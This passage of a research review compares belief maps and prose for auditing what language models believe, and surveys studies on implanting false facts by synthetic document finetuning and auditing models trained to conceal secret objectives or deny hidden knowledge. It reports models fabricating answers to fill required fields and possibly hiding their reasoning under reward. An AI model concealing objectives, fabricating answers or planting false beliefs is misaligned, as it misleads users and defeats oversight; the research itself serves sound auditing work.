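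For the versions they published, Giordano and Razniewski used a looser rule and kept every triple that appeared in at least three of the ten runs. On Babylon, this kept 12,738 triples, slightly more than an average run has, and discarded the other 76% of the distinct triples the model had produced.

Either rule suits someone who wants a stable reference work, but it can remove the errors an auditor is looking for, as BeliefBank's repairs can. Suppose that "antibiotic treats influenza" has a one in five chance of appearing in each run. It would survive the three-run rule less than 1% of the time (.2³ = .008) and the ten-run rule about 32% of the time. If the model also says this to one patient in five, that is a serious fault, and the combined map would probably not show it. A triple that recurs can also be false, and Giordano and Razniewski didn't check accuracy. An auditor does better to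 keep every triple and record how many runs it appeared in.

### Three ways to ask about tools and reptiles

A map can also change because the question does. Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023), in *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, tested this with 15 tools and 15 reptiles and amphibians. They used three tasks:

- listing the features of each item, then judging which features apply to which items
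- choosing which of two items is more similar in meaning to a third
- rating the similarity of every pair from 1 to 7.

They worked out a layout from each task, with similar items close together. They then rotated, shifted and rescaled one layout to fit another as closely as possible, and measured the share of variation in one that the other explains. A score of 1 means the two layouts are identical after this fitting.

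| Tasks compared | People | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Features and three-way choices | .96 | .72 |
| Features and ratings | .84 | below .50 |
| Three-way choices and ratings | .72 | below .50 |

The people's layouts agreed well even though the features came from Dutch-speaking Belgians and the other answers from Americans about two decades later. Suresh and colleagues suggest that people have a conceptual "core" that depends little on the task. A language model represents a word differently depending on the text around it, so it may have no such core. If they are right, a belief map describes the model only as it responds to requests for maps.

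The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because GPT-3's similarity ratings disagreed with everything else but its other two tasks agreed with each other as well as the weakest pair of tasks did for people. The human figures also combine answers from many participants, which averages out individual differences, and nobody measured whether one person would be as consistent across all three tasks. *The role of System 1 and System 2 semantic memory structure* (2026) casts some doubt on the idea that people have a single core, since it finds that their associations, definitions and categories form separate structures, none of which can be reduced to the others.

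### What later studies found

GPT-3 is several generations old, and later work covers only parts of the original experiment. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models* (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) tested 77 open models on the three-way task, with GPT-5.4 for comparison. Models trained to follow instructions produced more human-like layouts. Because the study used only one task, it can't show whether a model's layouts are consistent across tasks.

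In the closest follow-up, *From Associations to Activations*, Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) gave eight open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, two tasks on the same 5,000 nouns. In forced choice, the model picked the two words most closely related to a noun from 16 candidates. In free association, it named any five words it associated with the noun. The similarities between words in the forced-choice task had an average correlation of .43 with the similarities in the model's activations, compared with .18 for free association.

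So the two tasks gave different pictures of the same model, as Suresh and colleagues would expect. Schiekiera and colleagues attribute this to the tasks rather than to the model lacking a core structure. Free association scatters answers over a huge vocabulary, so two related words may share few responses, while forced choice makes the model compare every word with every other. This favors maps built from supplied concepts over open-ended crawls. But a model's activations correlated at .74 with the average of the other seven models' activations, much better than with its own behavior. When they predicted a model's activations from the other models and two standard measures of word similarity, adding forced-choice answers explained only about two percentage points more of the variation. Most of what forced choice revealed was therefore common to all the models, whereas an auditor usually wants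 to know what is particular to one.

Two studies of activations also weaken the idea that models have no core. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) had models infer concepts from dictionary-style descriptions and found that the models' representations converged on a structure that didn't depend on context. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) reports that a concept's representation changes with context, but the relations among its different versions stay consistent. Neither study shows that a model will express this structure consistently when asked for a map. None of these later studies gave one model all three of the original tasks, so it is still unknown whether the GPT-3 result holds for current models.

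### Telling a reworded belief from a missing one

A link that appears in some maps and not in others could reflect a firm belief that the model doesn't always mention. GPT-3's feature lists suggest how often this might happen. Its lists contained 786 of the 17,400 possible pairs of an item and a feature, but when Suresh and colleagues asked about every pair, it said yes to 7,845. People also leave things out. In *AI-enhanced semantic feature norms for 786 concepts*, Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) note that most people list a long neck as a feature of giraffes and swans, yet agree when asked that a beer bottle and a cello have one. Some of GPT-3's extra answers may only reflect a tendency to say yes, so a direct question needs more than one possible answer.

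Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *KScope*, developed a way to sort the answers to such a question. They write 20 paraphrases and collect 100 answers at a temperature of 1. For open questions, they first group answers that mean the same thing, so a change in wording doesn't count as a change of mind. Then they apply four statistical tests:

1. If clearly more than half of the answers are refusals or fall outside the options, the knowledge is absent.
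2. If the remaining answers could have come from guessing evenly among the options, it is also absent.
3. Otherwise, they eliminate options that are clearly less common than the rest until two are left.
4. If one of those two is clearly more common than the other, the knowledge is consistent. If not, it is conflicting.

Comparison with the correct answer then gives five classes. The counts below are invented and are for a question about the effect of antibiotics on how long influenza lasts.

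| No effect (correct) | Shorten it | Prolong it | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 6 | 4 | Consistent correct |
| 46 | 44 | 10 | Conflicting correct |
| 34 | 33 | 33 | Absent |
| 8 | 47 | 45 | Conflicting wrong |
| 5 | 90 | 5 | Consistent wrong |

A common alternative is *entropy*, a single number for how spread out the answers are. Xiao and colleagues point out that it can't always distinguish a model that splits mostly between two answers from one that gives a single answer most often. Entropy is about 1.37 both for answers split 45%, 45% and 10% and for answers split 60%, 20% and 20%.

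Xiao and colleagues tested nine models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families on two medical and two general sets of questions. The models had consistent knowledge, right or wrong, more often than conflicting knowledge, and when their knowledge conflicted, the correct answer was usually among the competing answers. They had consistent correct knowledge less often in medicine than in general subjects. Newer models may do better, but the method works for any model an auditor can question repeatedly.

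The class names can be misleading. The tests return "absent" whenever they can't rule out guessing, so too few answers will make real beliefs look absent. When Xiao and colleagues checked one model on one set of questions, the classes stabilized after about 100 answers. A model can also be classed as "consistent correct" when it gives the right answer 60% of the time, even though four in ten of its users would hear something else. An auditor should therefore report the counts along with the class.

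If the map is unstable, the auditor can ask the model about each important link directly, many times. If a link appears in three of ten maps but the model affirms it in 95 of 100 direct answers, the belief is firm and the maps that omit it are incomplete. If the direct answers are evenly split, the model was probably guessing when it included the link in a map.

### What each view makes of an unstable map

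Supporters of maps can accept most of these findings. They would treat a single map as a sample and look for links that recur across runs. But if direct questioning confirmed links found in all ten runs no more often than links found in only one, they would have little reason to prefer a map to a list of separate questions.

Researchers who see a map as a test treat instability as measurement error. They would ask how much of it comes from the run, the wording and the language, and how many repetitions would reduce it to an acceptable level, as they did for the medical trainees. But averaging removes only random error. If the English and Turkish maps still differ after a hundred runs each, no single score describes the model, and these researchers would have to report a separate score for each language.

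Researchers who read beliefs from activations see unstable maps as a reason to examine the activations instead of the text, because the two studies of concepts found more stability there. Their case would be weaker if activations varied with the wording as much as the answers do. *Do correct answers have stable latent knowledge support?* (2026) proposes two measures that could show this. One tests whether a piece of knowledge stays recognizable in the activations when the question changes, and the other tests whether the distances between different questions keep the same order. The paper starts from the idea that even a correct answer may rest on unstable knowledge, which would be a problem for a method that depends on finding one fixed representation of each belief.

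People who judge belief by conduct may not see a problem with a link that appears in 30% of maps, since a disposition can be weak. They would want to know whether the model recommends antibiotics in about 30% of consultations about influenza. An auditor could test this by taking a few hundred links that recur at different rates and comparing those rates with how often the model acts on each link. If the two were closely related, this group would have a good reason to use repeated maps as a quick way to forecast behavior. If they were unrelated, even a map that came out the same every time wouldn't help predict what the model will tell patients.

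## Whether maps reveal more than prose in direct comparison

An auditor might still learn more from an unstable map than from an equally unstable paragraph. To test this, researchers would have to ask one model for both a map and a paragraph on the same subject, then compare what each revealed about the model's beliefs. No published study seems to have done this, so any answer has to draw on studies that compare maps and prose in other ways.

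The closest thing to a direct comparison comes from two projects at TU Dresden that used GPT-5 mini. For *LLMpedia*, the model wrote encyclopedia articles. A second model split the articles into separate claims and checked them against Wikipedia. The triples come from the other project, in which Giordano and Razniewski compared 20 models' output with web pages.

| GPT-5 mini's output | Supported | Contradicted | Neither |
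|---|---|---|---|
| Claims in articles | 68.4% | 1.2% | 30.5% |
| Triples | 61.2% | 2.0% | 36.8% |

The articles look slightly more accurate, but the gap may have nothing to do with the form of the answer, since the projects used different subjects, sources and judges, and *LLMpedia* checked at most ten claims per article. Accuracy also doesn't measure how much a reader learns about the model's beliefs. *LLMpedia* mentions a paired test, with long articles and single-claim questions about the same subject, as a natural next step.

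### Do strict formats make models less accurate?

Auditors usually ask for triples in JSON, a text format with named fields that programs can read. If asking for JSON makes a model less accurate, its map will contain errors that the model wouldn't make in prose.

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024) reported that models scored lower on reasoning tasks when they had to answer in a strict format, but hardly any lower when they answered in prose first and then converted the answer. The effect depended on the task. Gemini 1.5 Flash did much better in JSON on DDXPlus, a set of medical diagnosis questions, perhaps because the format limited it to the valid options. In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt blamed the lower reasoning scores on badly designed prompts and on how the researchers extracted the answers. Kurt was writing for .txt, which sells software for structured output.

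A larger study supports part of each position. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested ten models on mathematics, science and logic questions, with and without a required format, and gave credit for correct answers even when the formatting was faulty. The six open models still lost between 0.9 and 6.6 percentage points on average when the prompt requested a format, and better instructions and examples recovered little of that loss. Three newer closed models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, lost nothing on average.

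The loss seems to come from shorter reasoning. The formatted answer was shorter than the same model's free answer to the same question in 71% of cases. In an extreme case from *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), GPT-4o mini solved 60% of hard mathematics problems in free text but 10% when it had to submit its answer through a form that left no room for working. When Lee and colleagues let models answer freely and then reformat their answers, most of the loss disappeared. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) also found that six small models did at least as well in JSON as in plain text when they reasoned freely first.

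Researchers disagree about the effect of *constrained decoding*, in which software blocks any next word that would break the format. Lee and colleagues found that it added little to the loss caused by asking for the format. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), it lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by another 25.3 points but Qwen3-8B's by only 1.2, so auditors should test it on the model they are auditing.

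These results matter most for links that a model has to work out, such as whether one claim follows from three others. A strict format should do little harm when the model only has to recall a fact, such as that a virus causes influenza. An auditor can avoid most of the problem by letting the model reason in prose before it fills in the map.

### When the form requires an answer

Requiring a model to fill in a field can affect its honesty much more than its accuracy. *PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) showed 13 models a social media post with its like and reply counts but not the text of the replies. The models were asked to describe how people had reacted, so any specific description was invented. They answered in prose, in JSON that allowed "insufficient evidence", or in JSON that required an answer in every field.

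| Model | Invented an answer in prose | In JSON with a way out | In JSON with required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 could detect that it had no evidence, and it reported this whenever the format allowed. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to fill in the required fields and explained why in prose, and Claude Opus 4.8 usually did the same. Writing in prose did not prevent Claude Sonnet 4.6 from inventing reactions, which it did in nearly every answer.

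A map that requires a relation for every pair of concepts would put GPT-5.5 in the same position, and the auditor would then mistake an answer given to complete the form for a belief. Usman tested facts missing from a document. Models might respond differently to gaps in what they learned in training, but a similar problem appears there too. Giordano and Razniewski used the GPTKB prompt, which allows an empty list, to ask about 100 things that don't exist, such as the "Helios Prize for Digital Arts". GPT-5.4 still returned triples for 22 of them, and Llama 4 Scout for 91.

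A second test by Usman suggests a remedy. GPT-5.5 had to fill in a form about a customer's phone call that nobody had transcribed. In all 20 trials, it invented the customer's mood, which it had to choose from a list. It never invented a quotation, because that field accepted free text and the model could write that no quotation was available. An auditor could therefore add a free-text field and a "no relation" option to each link.

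The format can also change a model's answer when many answers are acceptable. Parikh (2026), in *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, gave models 31 prompts such as "Name a tree", with and without a request for JSON. The most common answer across all models stayed the same for 28 of the 31 prompts. But individual models had 144 unusual answers that they gave repeatedly in chat, and JSON significantly changed how often they gave 76 of these. When asked for a color, Claude Fable 5 always named cerulean in JSON but never in chat.

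Most of the changes Parikh found brought models closer to the majority answer, so an auditor who compares two models by their JSON output may miss some of their differences. Naming a tree is not stating a belief, though, and a model's answer about the cause of influenza should be harder to change.

### What a triple drops

A triple has no place for qualifications such as "usually", "unless" or "in patients over 65". Many relations in technical documents hold only under certain conditions, and *Traceable Context-Enriched Knowledge Graph Generation with Induced Schemas* (Abolhasani, Ba and colleagues, 2026) points out that omitting those conditions can make a graph oversimplified or even contradictory. The paper's system adds *qualifiers* to each link to record when, where or under what conditions it holds.

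Researchers often remove details such as conditions, hedging and tense to make the links uniform. In *Security Mental Model*, Albalawi, Ghazinour and Melton (2018) drew maps from 44 people's written answers about online security. They first deleted numbers and conjunctions, a class of words that includes "if" and "unless". The extraction prompt for *LLMpedia* specifies claims without hedging. *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information* (2026) allows words such as "may" but requires each relation to be a single verb in the present tense, so "Doctors once treated influenza with antibiotics" would become a claim about what doctors do now.

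Some beliefs are too complex for a single link in a map. Calderon and colleagues avoided triples when they wrote their test questions because they wanted to include complex relations. One of their questions is what condition caused Erika Nordby to spend two hours without a heartbeat before she was revived. A map would have to split this fact into several links, which a reader would then have to put back together.

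A fixed list of relations makes a map easier to compare but narrows it further. When Giordano and Razniewski restricted GPT-5.4 to relations based on Schema.org, a public vocabulary for describing things on web pages, the share of triples that their sources supported rose from 54.9% to 77.3%, but coverage of the known facts fell from 24.6% to 11.7%. The share that the sources contradicted barely changed, from 6.2% to 5.9%. The restriction mainly removed statements that the sources neither supported nor contradicted, so an auditor would have seen fewer of the model's claims, and the remaining ones would have been little more accurate.

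### What prose leaves unstated

Prose can express all these conditions, but the writer decides which relations to mention and can avoid stating one by using a phrase like "the right treatment" in the invented example.

Statements in prose can also be hard to find. In *Graphologue*, Jiang, Dow and colleagues (2023) watched ten people use ChatGPT to learn about a subject, and several found its answers long and hard to navigate. The researchers then had GPT-4 mark the entities and relations in its own text as it wrote, and a program drew these as a diagram beside the text. Seven experienced users said this helped them grasp the main concepts and connections quickly. Since the diagram and the text contained the same statements, the benefit came from presentation, and an auditor could get it by marking up prose without asking the model for a map.

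### The antibiotic example in matched form

The original comparison between the map and the paragraph was unfair to prose. The examiner asked for general advice in one case and named five concepts in the other. Suppose the examiner asks the same model to explain in prose how the same five concepts are related, and gets this invented answer:

Penicillin is an antibiotic. Antibiotics kill bacteria but have no effect on viruses. A virus causes influenza, so antibiotics help only patients who also develop a bacterial infection, such as pneumonia.

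The table counts what each version contains. Another reader might divide the sentences a little differently.

| | General advice in prose | Prose about the five concepts | Map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| Pairs of concepts related, out of 10 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Contradictions | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Statements limited to some cases | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The second paragraph relates the same five pairs as the map. Naming the concepts was enough to get the model to relate antibiotics to influenza, and prose worked as well as triples. The map differs only in its fifth link, "antibiotic treats influenza", which omits a condition that the paragraph includes and therefore contradicts links 3 and 4.

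If the model would have written this paragraph, the contradiction came from the map format, and an auditor who reported it as a false belief would be wrong. A model that held the false belief might have written "so doctors treat it with antibiotics", in which case both the map and the prose would have revealed the error. The auditor can tell these cases apart by adding a qualifier to each triple. Link 5 no longer conflicts with the others once it includes "only if the patient also has a bacterial infection".

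Maps are still more practical to check because a program can check them directly, while a reader or another model must first find the claims in a paragraph.

### Maps that another model extracts from prose

An auditor could try to combine the strengths of maps and prose by letting the model write freely and having a second model turn the text into triples, but the second model then becomes a source of error. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Better Confidence Improve a Knowledge-Graph Audit?*, measured how large that error can be. They had four models extract facts from 500 documents, running one of them, Qwen3.5-27B, in two ways. An existing dataset lists 17,284 facts for these documents, using 96 kinds of relation.

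| Extractor | Extracted facts that were correct | Listed facts found |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 53% | 22% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, reasoning first | 51% | 20% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 42% | 21% |
| GPT-4.1 | 31% | 15% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 27% | 9% |

The first column leaves out the 10 to 19% of extracted facts that the researchers couldn't match to the dataset. The figure for Claude Sonnet 5 would fall to 46% if all of those were wrong and rise to 59% if all were right. At these rates, Claude Sonnet 5 would map a text that states 20 relations with about four correct links and four wrong ones, and GPT-4.1 would map it with about three correct links and seven wrong ones.

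Those rates are probably too pessimistic for an audit. An extractor has to choose among 96 relations and decide which names in a long document refer to the same thing, which is much harder than finding five links in three sentences. The dataset may also lack some true facts, so a correct extraction would count as an error. But even a far better extractor would add false links to a large map, and an auditor would be wrong to attribute them to the model being audited.

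An extractor can also add links that the writer never stated. The system in *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information* deliberately infers what a text leaves implicit, then has the same model reject inferences that lack support. Given the original advice about infections, such a system might infer that antibiotics are the right treatment for influenza, or that they aren't. Either link would reflect the extractor's beliefs about medicine, since the advice supports neither.

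Auditors should therefore keep the sentence behind each link and check the important ones by hand. In a simulation by Lin and colleagues, adding reviews of concepts that appear in many links left more errors than using the same effort to check individual facts. Correcting a shared concept could repair all its links at once, but many of the facts were also wrong for a second reason, so the correction didn't fix them.

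### Students' maps, essays and interviews

Studies of students can't settle the question either, because they mostly compare total scores. Anderson and Huang found a correlation of .69 between map and essay scores, so one accounts for about half of the variation in the other (.69² = .48). The two forms may therefore reveal different things, but the correlation doesn't show whether a map revealed a misconception that the essay didn't, because a student could get similar marks on both while making different mistakes.

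Novak's group found maps easier to read than interview transcripts, but the interviews already contained the information, since the researchers drew their first maps to make sense of the transcripts.

Some evidence also favors free writing. In *Using an LLM to Investigate Students' Explanations on Conceptual Physics Questions*, Savage and Rebello (2025) had GPT-4o mark students' written answers to three questions about energy and momentum, and sorted the incorrect explanations by type. The types differed from the wrong options in the multiple-choice version, so free writing revealed misconceptions that the test writers hadn't anticipated. The study didn't include maps, but a map with supplied concepts has the same weakness as a list of options. For example, a student can't reveal a mistaken idea about temperature if the examiner left temperature off the list.

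### A study that would settle the question

A fair test would measure how well each form helps people predict what a model will say elsewhere. It could work as follows:

1. Researchers choose perhaps 50 subjects and a list of concepts for each. They ask a model for a map and for prose about the same concepts, in separate sessions.
2. They allow the same number of requests and the same total length for both, and let the model reason first each time. The map includes qualifiers and a "no relation" option.
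3. People who have seen neither version write new questions about each subject, such as a patient asking what to take for influenza. The researchers put each question to the model many times and record how often it gives each answer.
4. One group of readers sees only the maps, a second sees only the prose, and a third sees neither. All three predict how often the model will give each answer.
5. A scorer who doesn't know which group made a prediction calculates its error.

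The equal number of requests matters because maps often get more. An examiner who asks separately about ten pairs of concepts, and then compares the result with one paragraph, is testing ten questions against one. The error could be a simple average:

error = average of (predicted share − actual share)²

Suppose the model recommends antibiotics in 30% of conversations about influenza. A reader who saw link 5 in the map predicts 50%, for a squared error of (.50 − .30)² = .04. A reader of the prose predicts 5%, for an error of .0625. A reader who saw neither, and assumed that a good model would rarely make this mistake, predicts 2%, for an error of .0784. On this question, the map improves the prediction more than the prose does.

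The third group is essential because strong models answer most questions correctly, so a reader could predict a model's answers well by looking up the right ones and ignoring the map. The researchers should report results separately for the questions the model often gets wrong, which are the ones an auditor cares about.

People who haven't seen the model's output should write the new questions, because a model's own questions may follow its explanation too closely. *Explain-Query-Test* (Asgari Taghanaki and Monteiro, 2025) used a simpler procedure in which models explained a topic, wrote questions based on their explanations and then answered them. The models did worse on these questions than the quality of their explanations suggested. A fluent paragraph might therefore lead readers to expect too much of a model, and so might a neat map.

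The new questions should also take the form that the model's users would choose. Asking for all the answers in JSON could give the map an unfair advantage, because many answers in Parikh's study changed with the format. A model that serves both patients and hospital software would need questions in both forms.

Two more groups of readers could show where any advantage comes from. One would read maps that people drew from the prose, and the other would read prose that people wrote from the maps. If the maps drawn from prose worked as well as the model's own maps, auditors could let models write freely and change only how they display the result. If the prose written from maps worked best, the benefit would come from asking the model for each link, and auditors wouldn't need a diagram.

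## Tests on models that were taught false facts

An auditor can predict a model's answers well without knowing what the model believes, and nobody can check what it believes in ordinary cases. If "antibiotic treats influenza" appears in a map but not in the model's prose, the auditor can't be sure which of the two is misleading. Nor can the auditor count the false beliefs a method misses without a full list of them. Researchers can instead train a model to treat a false statement as true, called an *implanted fact*, and test whether a method finds it, much as laboratories try a new blood test on samples whose contents they already know.

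### How researchers implant a fact

The most successful method so far is *synthetic document finetuning*, or SDF. Finetuning is further training of a finished model on a limited body of text. Slocum and colleagues, who implanted the false law of gravity mentioned earlier, worked in four steps:

1. They wrote a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the false fact is true, with background and consequences.
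2. A language model proposed kinds of document that might exist in that world, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers. It then wrote thousands of them and revised them.
3. The researchers put a marker at the start of each document and added an equal number of ordinary web pages. Without these precautions, the trained model tended to bring up the false fact in unrelated conversations.
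4. They trained the model to predict the next word of all this text, as in its original training.

A typical run used 40,000 synthetic documents, which cost about $80 to generate. Models usually came to believe the false fact after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents. Crediting the claims to famous institutions made little difference, but models trained on many kinds of document applied the false fact to distantly related questions much more often than models trained on paraphrases of one description.

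Researchers know what they taught, but not whether the model learned it. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that checking this requires essentially the same methods as finding out whether any other model holds a belief. An implanted fact is therefore useful only after several different tests indicate that the model has learned it.

### Whether the model really believes it

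Slocum and colleagues ran such tests on 24 false facts, which they implanted one at a time in Llama 3.3 70B.

| Kind of false fact | Example |
|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 |
| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV Golf league in 2022 |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
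| Egregious error | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance |

They compared SDF with two simpler methods. For prompting, they wrote 20 persuasive sets of instructions and used the best one. For *mechanistic editing*, they used AlphaEdit, a program that alters selected weights so that the model gives a different answer about a subject.

The tests of generality used tasks that depended on the false fact without mentioning it. For example, a model taught that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F had to write code for a smart oven, answer questions about safety in commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Prompted and SDF models usually applied the false fact, but in practical tasks they did so much less often when the fact was egregiously false. Edited models mostly failed to apply it.

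The methods differed more when researchers challenged the models' beliefs. They told the models that they had recently learned something false and should reason from first principles, asked them to find errors in text that repeated the false fact, and had another model argue against it for four turns. Models often abandoned prompted beliefs but mostly kept SDF beliefs unless the false fact was egregious. Longer reasoning didn't help models reject the false facts either, and Qwen3-32B changed sides in at most about 10% of its chains of thought. SDF models also don't seem to be just pretending to believe the fact, because a model told to pretend was much worse at maintaining the belief when asked to scrutinize its reasoning.

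In tests of the models' internals, ordinary truth probes classified most SDF facts as true, but they also classified most prompted facts as true, even though the models often abandoned those in debate. An auditor who relied on these probes would have rated firm and fragile beliefs alike.

Slocum and colleagues then tried a stricter probe on a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. They implanted 20 true facts as well as 20 false ones, so the probe couldn't succeed just by recognizing recent training. It still detected most of the false facts, but missed all the events after the training data ended and three of the five earlier events. Detecting a false fact doesn't prove that the model disbelieved it, because the synthetic documents used words such as "surprising" unusually often, and the probe may have picked up traces of that.

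Across models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, belief in the false facts stayed level or rose with size, and GPT-4.1, the most capable model tested, accepted them especially readily. Teaching a model about SDF beforehand made no difference. GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, so these results may not hold for current models.

### What researchers found in 2026

Slocum and colleagues had also added warnings that the documents were false, but these weakened belief only in egregiously false claims. Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026), in *Negation Neglect*, found that training a model on documents that flag a claim as false can make the model believe it. This happened in every model they tested, including Kimi K2.5 and GPT-4.1, and also with claims labeled as fictional. A developer who finetunes a model on articles debunking the myth that antibiotics treat influenza should therefore check that the model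 hasn't come to believe it.

A model can also learn a fact without using it. *Practical Learnings from Synthetic Document Finetuning* (Højmark and Scheurer, 2026) describes work at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems, in which models recalled implanted facts when asked but ignored them during tasks. Training on documents closer to the task helped the models use the facts. A map would probably contain such a fact, and an auditor could wrongly expect it to affect the model's work.

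SDF normally requires a new training run for each set of facts. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to train a single model that believes whatever fact appears in a tagged part of its prompt. On simple questions about new facts, the share of answers that acted on the fact without citing the prompt rose from 9% in the original Qwen3-8B to 65% after training on 100 other facts and 86% after 10,000. The beliefs were weaker than ordinary SDF beliefs when a user challenged them. Still, this method could let researchers test maps on hundreds of false facts without a new training run for each set.

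Sutradhar and Roger also rewarded the model for not mentioning the prompt. This raised the scores, but as with Google's penalty for shortcuts, the model may have learned only to stop mentioning its source. So they used the Jacobian lens to look for words such as "false" and "wrong" in the model's activations. The readings for these words were about as low as for true facts, which is some evidence that the model wasn't silently rejecting the claim.

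### Audits of models with known secrets

Other researchers have trained models to conceal something and then tested whether auditors could find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), one team at Anthropic secretly gave a model the aim of doing whatever it thought automatic graders would reward, even when it knew the grades were flawed. Four other teams audited the model, and three uncovered this aim. The auditing methods included searching the training data, questioning the model and reading its activations.

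*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) more directly compared questioning models with reading their internals. One model gave hints about a secret word, another followed a coded instruction, and a third tailored its advice to the user's gender. All three denied knowing their secret. A smaller model, acting as the auditor, identified the coded instruction and the gender more than 90% of the time when the model being tested continued a partly written reply or wrote the user's side of the conversation. These techniques worked much less well for the secret word.

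Internal readings also helped, but less. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, so the secret may not be active then. An auditor who uses probes should therefore record activations both while the model does a task that requires the belief and while it answers a question about it.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a larger comparison, with 56 models and 14 hidden behaviors, such as excessive deference to users. An automated auditor identified about 37% of the behaviors through ordinary conversation, and more than half when another model supplied many varied prompts that took the target out of its usual role as an assistant. Tools that examine a model's internals had mixed results, although one raised detection of opposition to AI regulation from 0% to 88% in one group of models.

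Some tools produced good evidence that the auditor failed to use. A test of maps should therefore score the auditor's conclusions, because a revealing link doesn't help if the auditor overlooks it among 300 others. These audits also suggest that maps would work badly on models that deliberately conceal things, since a request for a map is a set of direct questions. A model that only holds a false belief has no such reason to hide it.

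### Testing maps on implanted facts

No published study appears to have asked a model with implanted facts for a belief map. The closest is *ThinkEval* (Baser, Divakaran and Gurusamy, 2025), which builds a map before editing one fact. The model reasons step by step about a subject, a program turns the reasoning into triples, and people remove errors and add missing links. After the edit, the researchers use the links in the original map to question the model.

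In one case they used AlphaEdit to move Harry Potter's school from Hogwarts to Ilvermorny in Llama 3 8B. The edit passed the standard test of direct questions completely. But of 100 chains of questions that had led to Hogwarts, for example through his house, Gryffindor, 80 still did so at least some of the time. To measure this, Baser and colleagues calculate how much of each chain survives:

share surviving = chance of the original answers at every step after the edit ÷ the same chance before it

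If a model always gave the original answers to both steps of a chain before the edit, and afterwards gives them 80% of the time for the first step and 50% for the second, the share is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The overall score is an average that gives short chains more weight.

Over the full set of edits to Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit scored .509. Another method, ROME, scored .134 but damaged more of the surrounding knowledge. A single question about the edited fact would have shown neither the surviving links nor the damage. But Baser and colleagues didn't ask the edited model for a new map, so they couldn't discover links that the edit had created.

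A direct test of maps could work as follows:

1. Researchers choose plausible false facts, such as the one about Roman concrete, and write a group of linked false statements around each. They leave some consequences out of every document.
2. They implant each group with SDF and train a second copy of the model on true documents about the same subjects. The second copy shows how finetuning alone changes a map.
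3. They use practical tasks to check that the model acts on the false statements, and drop any that failed to take hold.
4. They ask for a map and a prose account of the same concepts, in separate sessions and with the same number of requests. They also take a probe reading for every statement on a prepared list.
5. The list mixes implanted statements with controls, which are false statements that the model consistently rejected before training and that no document supports. Judges who don't know which are which decide from the map or the prose what the model believes. The researchers fix the probe's threshold beforehand, using other facts.

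Each method then gets two scores:

hit rate = implanted statements detected ÷ all implanted statements

false-alarm rate = controls reported as beliefs ÷ all controls

In a hypothetical test with 40 implanted statements and 60 controls, judges who read the map flag 28 of the implanted statements and 12 of the controls. The hit rate is 28 ÷ 40 = .70, and the false-alarm rate is 12 ÷ 60 = .20.

How useful these rates are depends on how rare false beliefs are. If a real audit covered 1,000 false statements and the model believed 20 of them, they would give 14 correct detections and 196 false alarms, so only about 7% of the reports would be right. A prose account with a lower hit rate could still save the auditor time if it raised far fewer false alarms.

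### How far a false fact has spread

The statements that the researchers left out of the documents would test whether the model has connected the false fact to its other beliefs, which hit rates don't measure. Suppose the documents teach that Roman concrete absorbs methane, which seals its cracks. The model already knows that marshes release methane. If it has combined the two, its new map should link marshes to better-preserved Roman walls, even though no document mentioned marshes. If the map contains only the links from the documents, the model probably hasn't connected the false fact to what it already knew. The map may also keep the usual explanation, that lime in the concrete dissolves and refills the cracks, alongside the new one.

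Researchers could count how many of these consequences appear one step from the implanted fact, two steps from it, and so on. There is some evidence that the effects of finetuning weaken with distance. *Understanding LLM Generalization through Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained models on liberal and conservative conversations and found that the shift in opinion was smaller on less closely related questions, though it still affected a later task.

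Separate questions can also measure how a false fact spreads to other beliefs, but only if someone chooses the right questions. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* uses probes to test whether a false report of a new planet makes a model expect new astronomy textbooks. Hase and colleagues traced links by editing beliefs, and they likewise had to start with a fixed list of statements. With a map, the examiner has to include "marsh" among the concepts but doesn't have to think of its connection to Roman walls.

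### How implanted beliefs differ from ordinary ones

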